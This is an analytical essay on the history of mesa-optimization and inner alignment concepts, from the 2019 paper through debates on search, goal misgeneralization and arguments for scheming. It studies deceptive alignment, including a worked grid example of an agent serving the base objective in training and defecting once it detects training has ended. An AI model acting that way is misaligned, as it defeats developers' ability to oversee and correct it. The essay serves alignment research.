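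This argument uses the representation commitment as well as the search commitment. A path-finding program can be short because it stores a procedure and a criterion, "reach the exit", and works out the path from them. If the criterion took thousands of bits to state, the program would lose this advantage. But a short program need not be a search. "Keep your right hand on the wall" is also a very short rule, and it solves every maze whose entrance and exit are both in the outer wall. So a preference for short programs favors general rules over memorized answers, but whether the best short rule is a search depends on the task. If the base objective penalized long paths, the wall rule would do badly, which would favor search.

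Search also takes time to run. If training penalizes running time, the base optimizer is more likely to work out useful heuristics in advance and store them. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on time to work against mesa-optimizers, although they expect a penalty on length to favor them. They conjecture that the smallest or shallowest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem cannot be a mesa-optimizer. Every step of a computation in such a circuit needs its own gates, so trying many options takes many gates. Memory favors mesa-optimizers, because a network that can save intermediate results has more time to finish a search. They do not say which of these effects is strongest in practice, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how strongly realistic training methods select for mesa-optimizers.

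"Risks from Learned Optimization" also suggests that a system able to reason about how people optimize could probably reuse that machinery to optimize for itself. One commenter replaced "optimization" with "photosynthesis" in the same sentence, and the result was absurd. The comparison is a little unfair, because planning is a computation and photosynthesis isn't. Still, a model of other people's aims satisfies only the representation commitment. The suggestion assumes the use commitment at the point where that commitment most needs support.

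### Why the objective might be the wrong one

The claim that the objective may be the wrong one relies on more of the definition. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate it with cleaning robots that do well in training because they pursue a *proxy*, an aim that goes along with clean floors during training. One robot's mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well until it finds a way to scatter the dust and sweep again. Another robot's mesa-objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner, and it cleans well until it finds the soil in a potted plant. These examples depend on the use commitment, because if the first robot had only a habit of sweeping dusty floors, it would have no reason to make a clean floor dusty.

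*Risks from Learned Optimization* gives several reasons to expect proxies. The first is that training data may not identify the base objective. Even data that does identify it may not be enough. In the example of the button and the lamp, the timing of the reward is a clue to the base objective, but training still cannot distinguish a network that maximizes presses from one that maximizes light, because both behave the same way on the training data. Better data would help only if it made the two networks behave differently.

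Proxies also save work. An agent that directly pursued the base objective would have to figure out what leads to it every time. The base optimizer can do some of this work in advance and store the result as an objective. Evolution, for example, produced people who want food and company and dislike pain, all of which went along with reproduction among our ancestors. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who wants only to spread its genes. To know not to stub its toe, the child would have to realize that doing so slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

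A penalty on running time discourages search, but it also makes any mesa-optimizer that does arise more likely to have a proxy as its objective, because proxies are quicker to pursue. The Alignment Newsletter made the more general point that anything pushing training toward heuristics makes mesa-optimizers rarer, but makes those that do arise more likely to be pseudo-aligned.

Finally, some proxies are simpler than the base objective. Humans would have needed an innate model of DNA to aim at evolution's objective, because early humans could not see or touch anything that revealed DNA's existence. A desire for food is much simpler to specify because it relates directly to taste and hunger. Hubinger and colleagues expect that in most cases several pseudo-aligned mesa-optimizers will be simpler than any robustly aligned one, meaning one whose objective also agrees with the base objective in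 new situations. A 2022 argument for scheming relied much more heavily on simplicity.

### What counting objectives assumes

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that if many objectives fit the training data equally well, a mesa-optimizer can be pseudo-aligned in many more ways than it can be robustly aligned. They conclude that most mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective will be pseudo-aligned.

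Suppose the doors in the red-door training mazes share ten features that nothing else there has, such as being red, being tall and having a handle. Then 1,023 objectives of the form "reach something with these features" would earn full reward, one for each combination of one or more features. Developers could add mazes to distinguish between these objectives, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this to get exponentially harder as the base objective becomes more complex. About a million descriptions are shorter than 20 bits, for example, and about a billion are shorter than 30.

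Using such a count to make a prediction about a trained network assumes that training selects among objectives. The delivery firm's lookup table shows that this assumption need not hold. Any number of objectives fit the table's three entries, but nobody had to choose one to produce the table, and the number that fit does not affect where the table sends the van after a flood.

The reactive network, which turns toward red and otherwise follows the wall, is a less extreme case. Its training produced a target of sorts, and could have produced any of 1,023 other triggers instead. The number of possible triggers is a reason to expect the network to turn toward the wrong things in a new maze, but not to expect it to fetch a key from a far corner to reach one of them. That prediction requires an objective that the network uses to work out what to do.

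The count is also weak evidence unless the objectives are about equally likely. Hubinger and colleagues themselves argue that they are not, because training favors what is simple, quick to run and easy to reach in small steps. Later critics objected to the counting itself.

### Waiting for training to end

In deceptive alignment, a mesa-optimizer learns what the base objective is and serves it during training for the sake of a different objective of its own. Hubinger and colleagues propose three conditions for this:

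- The mesa-optimizer's objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens after training has changed its weights counts too.
- It can model the fact that training selects it for a base objective, and has some model of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates deceptive alignment with an agent that starts in the bottom left corner of a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach A, the top left corner, in as few steps as possible. The agent's own objective is to reach B, the top right corner. The agent acts in five episodes, and the first two are training. If it makes a suboptimal move in training, the base optimizer replaces the agent's objective with the base objective, and the agent goes to A from then on. The agent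 knows all this and wants to reach B in as many episodes as possible.

| Plan | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episodes 3 to 5 | Visits to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to B at once | B | A | A, A, A | 1 |
| Go to B in the second episode | A | B | A, A, A | 1 |
| Wait until training ends | A | A | B, B, B | 3 |

Waiting is best here, but only because all three conditions hold. An agent whose objective covers just the current episode gains nothing from later visits, so it goes to B immediately and training corrects it. An agent that doesn't know about the modification does the same. If the agent expected the threat of modification to be present in every episode, it would expect only one visit whether it went early or late, so it would gain nothing by waiting.

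A footnote in *Deceptive Alignment*, the forum-post version of this argument, loosens the first condition so that any way of gaining more by defecting later than by defecting now is enough. An agent whose objective covers a single long episode might then have a reason to wait, if the threat could pass before the episode ended.

The result also depends on how strongly training responds to a wrong move. In the example, one wrong move is enough to replace the objective. If each training visit to B instead had a one-in-four chance of replacing it, an agent that always heads for B would average about 3.4 visits, more than the three it gets by waiting. The two strategies break even when the chance is one in three. Hubinger and colleagues note that gradient descent reacts only slightly to any single mistake. But real training has many steps, so small changes can add up.

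Hubinger and colleagues also consider an agent that cannot tell which episode it is in, but can go to B with a fixed probability each time. They put the best probability at about 0.61, but the payoffs in the example give 5/9, or about 0.56. At that probability the agent averages 1.13 visits, only slightly more than the single visit it gets by always going to B. Most of the advantage of deception in this example therefore comes from recognizing when training has ended. They doubt that developers could hide the end of training from an advanced system, since deployed systems face new problems and run for longer than they did in training.

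### Internalizing the base objective or modeling it

With enough varied training, a mesa-optimizer may have to represent the base objective fully to score well. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two ways this can happen. In *internalization*, training adjusts the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In *modeling*, the network learns the base objective as a fact about its situation, perhaps from its input, and its own objective can remain different.

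They describe three states in which training might end. Imagine that the delivery van's program is a network in training, that the firm rewards cheap routes, and that the network scores routes by how long they stay near the market. Training could lead to any of these:

- *Internal alignment*: the part that scores routes changes until it adds up costs.
- *Corrigible alignment*: the part that scores routes comes to mean "whatever the firm rewards", and the network looks this up in its model of the firm.
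- *Deceptive alignment*: the part that scores routes still favors the market. The network knows that the firm rewards cheap routes, and returns cheap ones until the firm can no longer change it.

The van takes the same routes during training in all three states. "Corrigible" here means only that the network defers to what the firm rewards, which may not be what the firm intends.

Training barely changes the objective of a network in the deceptive state. If "near the market" were replaced with "near the river" in that objective, the network would still return cheap routes, for the same reason. Hubinger and colleagues describe such an objective as "crystallizing", meaning that it stays fixed except for random drift and any effect of a penalty on length or running time. If the network still mixes its own aim with the firm's, or defects too early, it makes visible mistakes and training continues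 to adjust the objective. Hubinger and colleagues think this mixed state is unstable and that a more competent network will move either to full deception or to robust alignment.

They are less sure which of the three states is most likely. An internally aligned network takes the least computation to run, since it doesn't need to work out what its developers reward or look for chances to defect. Carlsmith later discussed the computation needed for this extra reasoning as the main argument against expecting schemers that is based on the properties of the finished model. But an internally aligned network has to store the whole base objective, while the other two kinds can pick up parts of it from their surroundings.

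Corrigible alignment requires the network's objective to point to a model of the base objective, so it cannot arise until the network has such a model. By then, a network that meets the three conditions has probably become deceptive. It then behaves as well as a corrigible network would, which removes most of the pressure to become corrigible. The outcome may depend on whether the network learns what its training rewards before training has corrected its objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this analysis speculative.

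### The separation commitment

In this account, training can change a network's objective while its knowledge and planning ability stay the same, or change those while the objective stays the same. This is the *separation commitment*. When the base optimizer modifies the agent in the grid, the agent's target changes from B to A, but the agent can still navigate. Modeling requires the network's knowledge to grow while its objective stays the same, and crystallization requires this to continue for the rest of training. Hubinger and colleagues also rely on the separation when they worry that an update after a defection might leave a network's objective unchanged but improve its planning, so that it makes no more detectable mistakes.

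The definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require the objective to be stored separately. A route-finder with one line of code for scoring routes does store it separately, but a network could search without doing so. TreeQN, a game-playing network with a built-in tree, estimates the value of the situations at the tips of its tree. Each estimate combines what is likely to happen from there with how much it counts. If the game began to award points for different events, the network would have to relearn all these estimates, because they don't store what earns points separately from what tends to happen.

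Hubinger and colleagues come closest to stating the commitment when they explain why proxies might develop first. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given what the other parts already do, so parts that depend on few others should appear early. A robot pursuing a proxy has to predict how its actions affect the proxy, while one pursuing the base objective may also have to predict how the proxy affects that objective. They therefore expect competence at proxies to come first, if a mesa-optimizer's computation "neatly factors in this way". They do not repeat this condition in their argument about deceptive alignment, though that argument relies on a similar division.

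A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* thought that training on real tasks might well produce broadly capable systems that do not divide into "two clean parts (mesa objective + capabilities)". Such a system would have no single obvious mesa-objective in new situations. The commenter gave the example of people, who are often unsure of their goals and sometimes change them. Someone might plan to have a family, then decide that public service is more fulfilling. The commenter thought this possibility undercut the paper's story but did not find it reassuring, because a system that changes its objective might be even more dangerous.

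Separation can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a network's representation of corner B uses the same weights as its map of the grid. Each update that improves the map then shifts the target slightly. For a while, the network might still represent the fact that training rewards A while aiming at B, and modeling requires only that. But crystallization would be less secure, because the target could shift a long way over the rest of training even with no selection against it.

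### The grid without search

A lookup table with two entries, "go to A in the first two episodes" and "go to B after that", could produce the deceptive behavior in the grid. It would visit B three times, and training would never change it, although it contains no search and no objective. But training gives no reason to expect the second entry. It rewards going to A in the first two episodes and has no effect on the other three, so the second entry could just as well be "go to A" or "stay where you are". For the agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe, the later visits to B don't depend on chance, because they follow from an objective it already has and facts it knows.

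Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) illustrates a similar contrast with a robot that is meant to put strawberries in a metal bucket but has learned to throw them at the brightest thing around. Its programmers test it at night beside a streetlight. If the robot is a collection of reflexes, it throws the strawberries at the streetlight, and the programmers notice and correct it. If it is a very smart mesa-optimizer, it may foresee the correction and put the strawberries in the bucket until nobody is watching.

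Many systems fall between these two. An agent could wait in the grid without listing policies and scoring them. It could infer in one step that going to B now would prevent the later visits. Or it could apply a rule learned elsewhere, such as "go along with whoever can change you for as long as they can", which might have earned reward in tasks where an overseer punished impatience. Both agents would wait, and neither need be a mesa-optimizer under the 2019 definition. The argument still holds without explicit search as long as something in the network connects the network's aim with its information about training.

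The argument needs the use commitment, because an encoded preference for B makes no difference unless it affects what the agent does. It also needs half of the separation commitment, since the agent has to learn that training rewards A without coming to aim at A itself. It doesn't need the other half, because the agent would have the same reason to wait if a modification ruined its ability to navigate along with its objective.

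The argument depends most on coherence, meaning that the agent has the same objective in the fifth episode as in the first. The agent gives up a visit to B in the first episode for the sake of visits in the last three, which makes sense only if it will still want to reach B then. Hubinger and colleagues assumed that search would provide coherence, so a version of the argument without search would require another reason to expect it.

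## 2019–2022: objectives without search, and objectives read from behavior

Within weeks of the 2019 paper, Abram Demski objected that its definition left out systems that steer toward a result without comparing options. Over the next three years, other researchers stopped requiring search, and some stopped requiring a represented objective. Each change made the definition cover more systems, including real ones that researchers could test, but knowing that a system has a "goal" in the wider sense lets them predict less about it.

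### Selection and control

Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* divides optimizers into two kinds. A selection process constructs and evaluates options one after another. Only its final output matters, and trying one option doesn't change how good the others are. The delivery firm's route-finder is a selection process. A control process acts in the world and gets one attempt. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, for which each turn affects which turns are still available.

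Demski went through some familiar systems, starting with the bottle cap, to see where they begin to resemble agents. A thermostat has a sensor, a heater to switch on and off, and a rule for correcting the temperature. Real thermostats also store a target temperature, which anyone can find and change to make the room warmer or cooler. A thermostat therefore clearly meets the representation and use commitments. But it never compares one course of action with another, so it isn't an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski pointed out that a more complicated thermostat, with many sensors and many kinds of correction, might not store its target in any single place, and he thought plants were like this.

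A guided missile may also have a simple model of the world, which tracks where its target is. But it probably gets its course from a formula. If the target crosses its line of sight at 200 meters per second and the missile flies at 800, trigonometry gives the answer directly, which is to point about 14.5 degrees ahead of the target. The missile calculates one heading and never has a second one to reject. So under the 2019 definition it has no goal, even though Demski describes it as "explicitly reasoning about how to achieve an objective represented within that world-model". (He wasn't sure how actual missiles work.)

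A chess program does both selection and control. Playing is a control problem because the program can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by examining and scoring many possible ones. Demski called this the best known way to build a very powerful controller, and such a program meets the definition. But he thought systems become agent-like somewhere before this stage. When a controller searches, it does so inside a model, so it can select well but control badly, like the route-finder with an outdated map.

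Demski couldn't draw an exact line between selection and control. He considered defining selection by perfect feedback on each option, but a chess search counts as selection even though it only estimates how good its moves are, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. He also considered defining control by whether early choices affect later ones. But a gambler choosing between slot machines doesn't change their odds, and Demski still counted this as control because every pull wins or loses real money. He ended up half inclined to treat selection and control as two ways of analyzing a system instead of two kinds of system. That would complicate the structure commitment, because whether a network contains a search would then depend partly on the analyst.

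In 2019 he still thought the difference affected the risk. A powerful controller might be severely misaligned, he wrote, but not through a planned "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it no longer needs to. He added that nobody understood mesa-optimizers well enough to say this with confidence. If he was right, a theory without search can still explain why a system competently does the wrong thing, but not why it would deceive anyone.

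### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett made a blunter complaint in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* He imagined a network that plays a maze game with chests and keys. Going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward, and a simple network can do it without planning. It moves toward a key if one is in sight and otherwise follows the wall. An observer would think that it wanted keys and was working out how to get them. But its only selection is picking the action with the highest number in the last layer, which every DQN does. If the network kept collecting keys where they were worthless, its developers would have the problem the 2019 paper warned about, even though the network wasn't a mesa-optimizer.

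He also thought that people didn't meet the definition, although they were supposed to be the prototypical mesa-optimizers. He estimated that a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives when making a decision, so the decision depends mostly on the habits that suggest those alternatives. He took "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the objective, which he predicted would be very difficult with a brain.

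One commenter replied that the September 11 attackers must surely have searched through possible plans. Another commenter compared three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol reads and makes friends, and would leave only if she came across an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and works on escaping for one. If the prison has five layers of security, each 90 percent reliable, Carol has about one chance in 100,000 of finding all five open. Bob is nearly as dangerous as Alice, because he can arrange for all five layers to fail together. The commenter concluded that the important question is whether optimization for a misaligned goal explains an appreciable part of a system's behavior, not all of it.

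This is a good answer to Barnett's point about people and to Filan's question about spending much of his day on autopilot. The example requires very little search, but it still requires coherence, because Bob would not get out of prison if he spent his hour of planning on a different goal each evening.

Barnett preferred the term *malign generalization*, which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk. A system generalizes malignly if, when deployed, it causes something so bad that its developers would have preferred it to fail completely. The definition doesn't refer to goals or to anything inside the system. Wei Dai asked what concrete failure Barnett had in mind.

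### A lander that seeks red

Barnett answered in January 2020 with *Malign generalization without internal search*. He imagined training an agent on Lunar Lander, a simple game in which a spacecraft has to set down on a landing pad. A patch of ground is a pad if it has a flag on each side, but in training every pad is also red. Barnett's agent has learned three rules:

| What the agent observes | Left thruster | Right thruster |
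|---|---|---|
| red ground to the left | 45% | 50% |
| red ground to the right | 50% | 45% |
| red ground directly below | 35% | 35% |

The agent observes, applies the rule that fits, and observes again. It has no list of possible descents and no function to score them. If its developers then use it somewhere with blue pads and a red crater, it will fly competently to the crater. (For anyone who thought a safe landing in a crater wasn't much of a catastrophe, Barnett suggested a lunar vehicle that veers off into one.)

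Barnett noted that calling this agent mistaken about where the pad is is a human way of talking, since the agent is right about where the red ground is. More knowledge of the world won't correct the agent, because it makes no purely factual error. In that respect it resembles a system with the wrong objective more than one with a false belief, even though it has no objective function.

Hubinger replied that an agent built this way is still an optimizer, with an objective that depends on the case. He thought such piecewise objectives were quite natural and wouldn't make a network much harder to interpret. Barnett countered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. Someone could write down an objective that this person maximizes, but it would only repeat the instructions. In the same way, one could describe a calculator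 as maximizing the probability of displaying whatever its program displays.

The disagreement hardly matters with three rules, but with ten thousand, an objective assembled from the rules could be as long as the policy and predict nothing more. Barnett's practical concern was that researchers might build tools to find a network's objective and use them on networks that have none. Hubinger worried more about an objective that changes in a feedback loop with the agent's optimization. Such a loop, which he thought occurs in people, would make the objective much harder to separate from the rest of the system.

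Hubinger also doubted that a system could have skills robust enough to pose a serious risk without optimization, though he remained "pretty uncertain". Barnett had tried to address this point by letting the rules call complicated subroutines, such as one that proves a theorem or one that computes the fastest route to Paris. These subroutines may well search, but the failure occurs in the outer loop that decides when to call them, which does not search.

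A reader objected with the example of an agent that cries when in pain, smiles at an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action likely to produce the most grandchildren. The reader had misunderstood this part of the proposal and later withdrew the objection, but the example still shows a limit to Barnett's case. When one subroutine does almost everything and always searches for ways to achieve the same goal, the outer loop barely matters, and the agent is a mesa-optimizer with two reflexes. By contrast, an agent that searches for a route on one occasion and a proof on another could do great damage by running the wrong subroutine, but it has no lasting objective that would give it a reason to wait until training ended.

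### The case for keeping search

One commenter on Barnett's first post argued that the narrower concept could be useful. If all the most worrying models search, at least to the extent that people do, researchers might be able to divide them into parts, either by designing them that way or with tools for looking inside them. The commenter was unsure whether all such models do search.

Another defense came in answer to a reader who doubted that the difference between a mesa-objective and a behavioral objective was important. The reader observed that a trained DQN plays as if to maximize its score, and that this description predicts its behavior as long as its value estimates hold up, while a searching agent whose model of the world fails in new situations may do nothing one would expect from its mesa-objective. One of the paper's authors accepted the second point but counted it in favor of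 the distinction, arguing that treating any system as an agent with an objective is an approximation that fails somewhere. Someone who knows that a system evaluates X internally and acts on the evaluation can expect trouble where the evaluation loses its connection to the rest of the system, but someone who knows only that the system seems to pursue X can't tell when that will stop. This is a good reason to want to know the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mechanism must be search, since knowing the missile's formula would help in the same way.

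Mikulik, another co-author of the 2019 paper, was happy to drop the search requirement. He separated two claims that the paper had combined. "Optimisers" is the claim that optimizers are a good description of agents, and "Mesa≠Base" is the claim that, whatever the right description is, agents' own goals generally differ from the reward. He cared about Mesa≠Base, which requires only that a system's goal differ from the criterion used to select it. He couldn't think of a view of goals, even Dennett's, that would rule this out. But he thought talking only about malign generalization would give up too much, because he expected solutions to come from a definite view of how agents work.

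Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who wrote for the Alignment Newsletter, distinguished three things that people might worry about:

- an AI that generalizes badly in any way at all;
- an AI that generalizes badly in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal that differs from the base objective;
- an AI that contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function.

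Shah worried about all goal-directed systems, whether or not they use explicit search, and thought the 2019 paper had led most of its readers to worry only about those that do. Mikulik agreed, and admitted that he usually used "mesa-optimiser" to mean any goal-directed system, though "strictly that's sinful". On this reading, the distinction between base and mesa-objectives doesn't depend on search. It doesn't require a goal represented inside the network either, because Shah defined goals by Dennett's intentional stance, under which a system has a goal if treating it as having one helps predict its behavior. Mikulik, however, thought goals were more than interpretation, since neuroscientists can study how motivation works in the brain.

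### Learning with frozen weights

In August 2020 Demski returned to the topic of control because of reports that some reinforcement-learning agents kept improving at a task after their weights stopped changing. The task was a bandit problem, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each episode brings new machines, so a good policy tries several and then sticks with the best. Demski had thought that a trained controller, which he now called a mesa-controller, might be less worrying than a mesa-searcher because it doesn't plan strategically using a model of the world. An agent that had learned its own reinforcement-learning algorithm would be a counterexample, because it could adapt to new situations and behave in novel and clever ways even if it never searched.

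Shah thought the bandit agents provided about zero evidence that a network's weights encode a search, because any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. In the same way, the moves of a network playing Pong have to depend on where the ball is. Demski revised his text to concede that the evidence was slight, but he still expected inner alignment problems to be frequent.

His own example, a weather model, shows why it is hard to tell whether a model contains a second learner. The model might learn that rain always lasts two days, that each rainy day makes another more likely, or that the patterns themselves drift from month to month. Each version is better than the last at adjusting to what it has just seen, without any change to its weights, and eventually the model resembles a general learning algorithm. But it might still be only a very good model of the weather.

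Demski later went further in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, arguing that equally effective mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers are equally concerning because the consequences are the same. He also called "search" an incredibly ambiguous concept, describing a continuum from brute-force search to memorized strategies. His claim about consequences is hard to deny, but only because "equally effective" requires so much of the controller. A controller as effective as the agent in the three-by-three grid would have to recognize that going to B now would reduce its later visits. The claim doesn't establish whether training produces such controllers.

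*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an article from August 2022, disputes the reasons for expecting trained networks to use search. It argues that search takes computation and memory that a network with fixed resources could use for a better policy, and that gradient descent's preference for short programs, which had seemed to favor search, is far too weak to make up the difference. Hubinger and colleagues had already expected a penalty on running time to discourage search, so the disagreement is largely about how much ordinary training resembles such a penalty. The article applies its conclusion only to search, and allows that gradient descent might still select for control or goal-directed behavior.

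### Hubinger's tree of definitions

By late 2020 people were using "inner alignment" in two senses. Some kept the 2019 meaning, which applies only to mesa-optimizers. For others it meant avoiding any failure in which a system's capabilities carry over to new situations and its objective doesn't. Hubinger tried to sort this out in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, which defines a family of properties:

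| Property | When a system has it |
|---|---|
| Impact alignment | It does nothing that people would judge bad or dangerous |
| Intent alignment | Perfect pursuit of its behavioral objective would be impact aligned |
| Capability robustness | It pursues its behavioral objective well even in new situations |
| Objective robustness | Perfect pursuit of its behavioral objective would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective |
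| Inner alignment | Perfect pursuit of its mesa-objective would be acceptable by the standard of the base objective |

In this scheme, a base objective is outer aligned if every model that performs perfectly on it, given unlimited data, is intent aligned.

The properties form a tree in which solving the lower problems solves the one above. Intent alignment and capability robustness together give impact alignment. Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment. Inner alignment is at the bottom, as one way of getting objective robustness. Hubinger's reasoning was that a mesa-optimizer's behavioral objective should match its mesa-objective, so aligning the mesa-objective aligns the behavioral one. (The cleaning robot with a false belief about dirt is a case where they don't match.)

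A model that isn't a mesa-optimizer can still be objective robust, so a represented objective is now a special case. The red-seeking lander is capability robust but not objective robust, and inner alignment doesn't apply to it because it isn't a mesa-optimizer. The 2019 definition of deceptive alignment included a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger later classed deceptive alignment as an inner alignment problem "assuming that deception requires mesa-optimization", and otherwise as an objective robustness problem.

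One reader applied the tree to the case of an AI researcher who means well but unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. Her behavior shows a good objective, so she is intent aligned, but the result is a catastrophe. The tree implies that she lacks capability robustness, but the reader couldn't see how. The same reader complained that nobody knew what "perfect inverse reinforcement learning" was. Three of the six definitions depend on it because they mention the behavioral objective, and the definition of outer alignment depends on it indirectly.

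### A perfect description of behavior

By 2021 there were two approaches to the subject. In the *objective-focused* approach, which Hubinger took, researchers ask which objective a model has and whether it is the right one. In the *generalization-focused* approach, which Shah favored, they ask how the model will behave in situations unlike training, and talk of objectives is useful only if it helps predict that behavior.

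The main argument against relying on behavioral objectives is that one inferred perfectly, from unlimited observations, would just restate the policy, as the bottle cap's objective does. Suppose a lander lands well on a sharp image and crashes on a blurred one. The objective "land when the image is sharp and crash when it is blurred" fits everything the lander does, so even the crashes, which look like failures of capability, count as successes. No system would ever fail when judged by an objective inferred this way. Anyone who had such an objective would already know whether the model is safe.

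One could instead infer that the lander "wants" to land and treat its crashes as mistakes. But that requires a way to tell a mistake from a strange preference, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that observation can't provide one. Inferring the objective from training behavior alone would bring back the ambiguity of the red-door mazes. The objective-focused approach works best when a model plans using an internally represented objective that researchers can find without relying on its behavior.

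Shah's approach also changes the role of the base objective. Imagine two development teams that train the same network in the red-door mazes, from the same starting weights and with the same random choices. One team's reward function gives 1 for reaching a door, and the other's gives 1 for reaching something red. Gradient descent never receives the functions themselves, only the rewards they assign in training, and there the two agree every time:

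> If R₁(s, a) = R₂(s, a) for every situation s and action a that occurs in training, then θ₁ = θ₂.

Both teams end up with identical weights. If the network goes to the chair in a maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first team's function scores this as a failure and the second team's scores it as a success. How a base objective would score behavior outside training therefore doesn't affect the model that training produces. For this reason, Shah counted a base objective as outer aligned if it rewards the desired behavior in the training situations. The remaining problem is to make sure the model never does anything catastrophic in other situations.

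Mikulik's Mesa≠Base still applies despite this, because the network may head for red things when its developers wanted it to head for doors. But that is an error only because the developers wanted something else. The score the reward function would give in a maze that never came up in training is not evidence about how the network turned out.

The generalization-focused approach also leaves some questions open. One commenter asked about a model that hacks the computer it is training on and starts causing catastrophes over the internet. Because this happens during training, it isn't obviously a failure to generalize. The approach also needs a way to separate clumsy failures from competent ones, since a capable system pursuing the wrong thing could do far more harm than an inept one that causes accidents. Its supporters kept "objective" as a rough label for the competent kind and accepted that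 the boundary was fuzzy.

John Wentworth added a third definition, which counts something as an inner alignment failure only if it results from imperfect optimization in training. The three definitions sort the same networks differently:

| Network | Hubinger | Shah | Wentworth |
|---|---|---|---|
| searches for red things, flawless in training | inner failure | inner failure | not inner |
| turns toward red by reflex, flawless in training | not inner | inner failure | not inner |
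| searches for slightly the wrong thing, and still makes mistakes in training | inner failure | unclear | inner failure |

So by this time, readers could learn little about a real network from a report of "inner misalignment" unless the report also defined the term.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reports the best-known experiment of the period. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game with procedurally generated levels in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent avoided obstacles as skillfully as before but headed for the end of the level instead of the coin.

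They distinguished this from a failure of capability, which they illustrated by changing the contrast of the image the agent receives. They defined goal misgeneralization as the case where "capabilities generalize OOD, but policy pursues the wrong goal" (OOD means "out of distribution", or in situations unlike training). They also described the policy as goal-directed, and all of these claims concern its behavior.

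The result fits several accounts of the agent. It might represent the end of the level as a destination and plan how to get there, or it might have a habit of moving right and a set of skills for dodging obstacles. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish between these, because both kinds of agent would run past it. Other researchers later looked inside agents that navigate mazes. The coin experiment does show that a real network can learn a skill that transfers and apply it toward the wrong outcome. In 2019, this had been a thought experiment about red doors.

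When the researchers first reported this work in 2021, they said that it was not a demonstration of mesa-optimization. They called it an "objective robustness" failure because many people associated inner misalignment with mesa-optimizers, but noted that it would count as inner misalignment under the generalization-focused approach. Later writers could therefore use the term, and by 2022 people were describing existing AI systems as clear examples of inner misalignment. This was correct in Shah's sense, but a reader who had learned the term from the 2019 paper would have thought that somebody had found a network with an objective stored inside it.

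*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) added more cases. In one, an agent has to visit colored spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert partner visits them correctly, and the agent learns to follow it closely. If the researchers turn the agent's view upside down, the agent gets stuck near the top of the map, which is a failure of capability. If they replace the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent follows it just as closely and collects negative rewards. The paper describes this behavior as "demonstrating clear capabilities but an unintended goal".

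In the paper's account, an ideal agent would follow the anti-expert at first, then notice the negative reward and stop trusting its partner. The agent had access to this information, but training had never given it a reason to act on it. "Go where the partner goes" is enough to describe what it learned, and a controller like a missile's could carry that out. The paper's general account of misgeneralization applies to any learning system and includes an example without deep learning, so it doesn't depend on what neural networks contain.

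Both sides of the debate over counting arguments have since cited the CoinRun result. Placing the coin randomly in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem. A critic of counting arguments saw this as evidence against them. Astronomically many strange rules would fit those few extra episodes and still fail elsewhere, but the network learned to go for the coin, presumably because the strange rules are more complicated. A defender answered that even after giving simpler rules more weight, the unwanted ways of generalizing vastly outnumber the wanted ones. The critic then asked why the same reasoning didn't rule out image classifiers and language assistants, which generalize well enough for everyday use.

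The critic is right that the number of rules alone predicts very little. But the repair was easy partly because the researchers knew that the coin's position was the ambiguous feature and could vary it. Developers who don't know which feature their model relies on are less able to choose useful extra episodes.

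## 2022–2023: what arguments for scheming kept of the 2019 picture

A behavioral definition of goals can't help predict scheming, because a schemer in training behaves just like an honest model. So anyone who argues that training is likely to produce schemers has to make some claim about what is inside them. Several long arguments of this kind appeared in 2022 and 2023, along with a proposed remedy that assumes a similar structure. All of them refer to an AI's goals, but they differ in what has to be true of the network.

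### Hubinger: a model in three parts

Evan Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) makes the boldest of these arguments, that deceptive alignment is the default outcome of machine learning. Hubinger imagines developers who keep finding situations in which their model fails and train it on those too, until it can score well only by fully understanding what they want. The model might then be internally aligned, corrigibly aligned or deceptive, the three end states of the 2019 paper, and it would behave perfectly in training in every case. Which end state results therefore depends on the inductive biases of training. Hubinger compares this to a classifier that learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another. When researchers swap the colors, the classifier always sorts by color, although sorting by shape fit the training data equally well.

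Hubinger borrows an analogy from Buck Shlegeris that had also appeared in Mark Xu's *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?* (2020). (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual form of gradient descent.) In it, three people follow the Bible perfectly. Jesus wants exactly what God wants. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics, but he obeys because he fears Hell. There is only one way to be Jesus and a few ways to be Luther, but a Pascal can care about anything. Xu concluded that a random model that does well on the base objective is likely to be a Pascal.

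To make the comparison more concrete, Hubinger divides a model into a world model, an optimization procedure that can pursue some goal within it, and a mesa-objective. He measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write down the model's algorithm:

> length = world model + optimization procedure + mesa-objective

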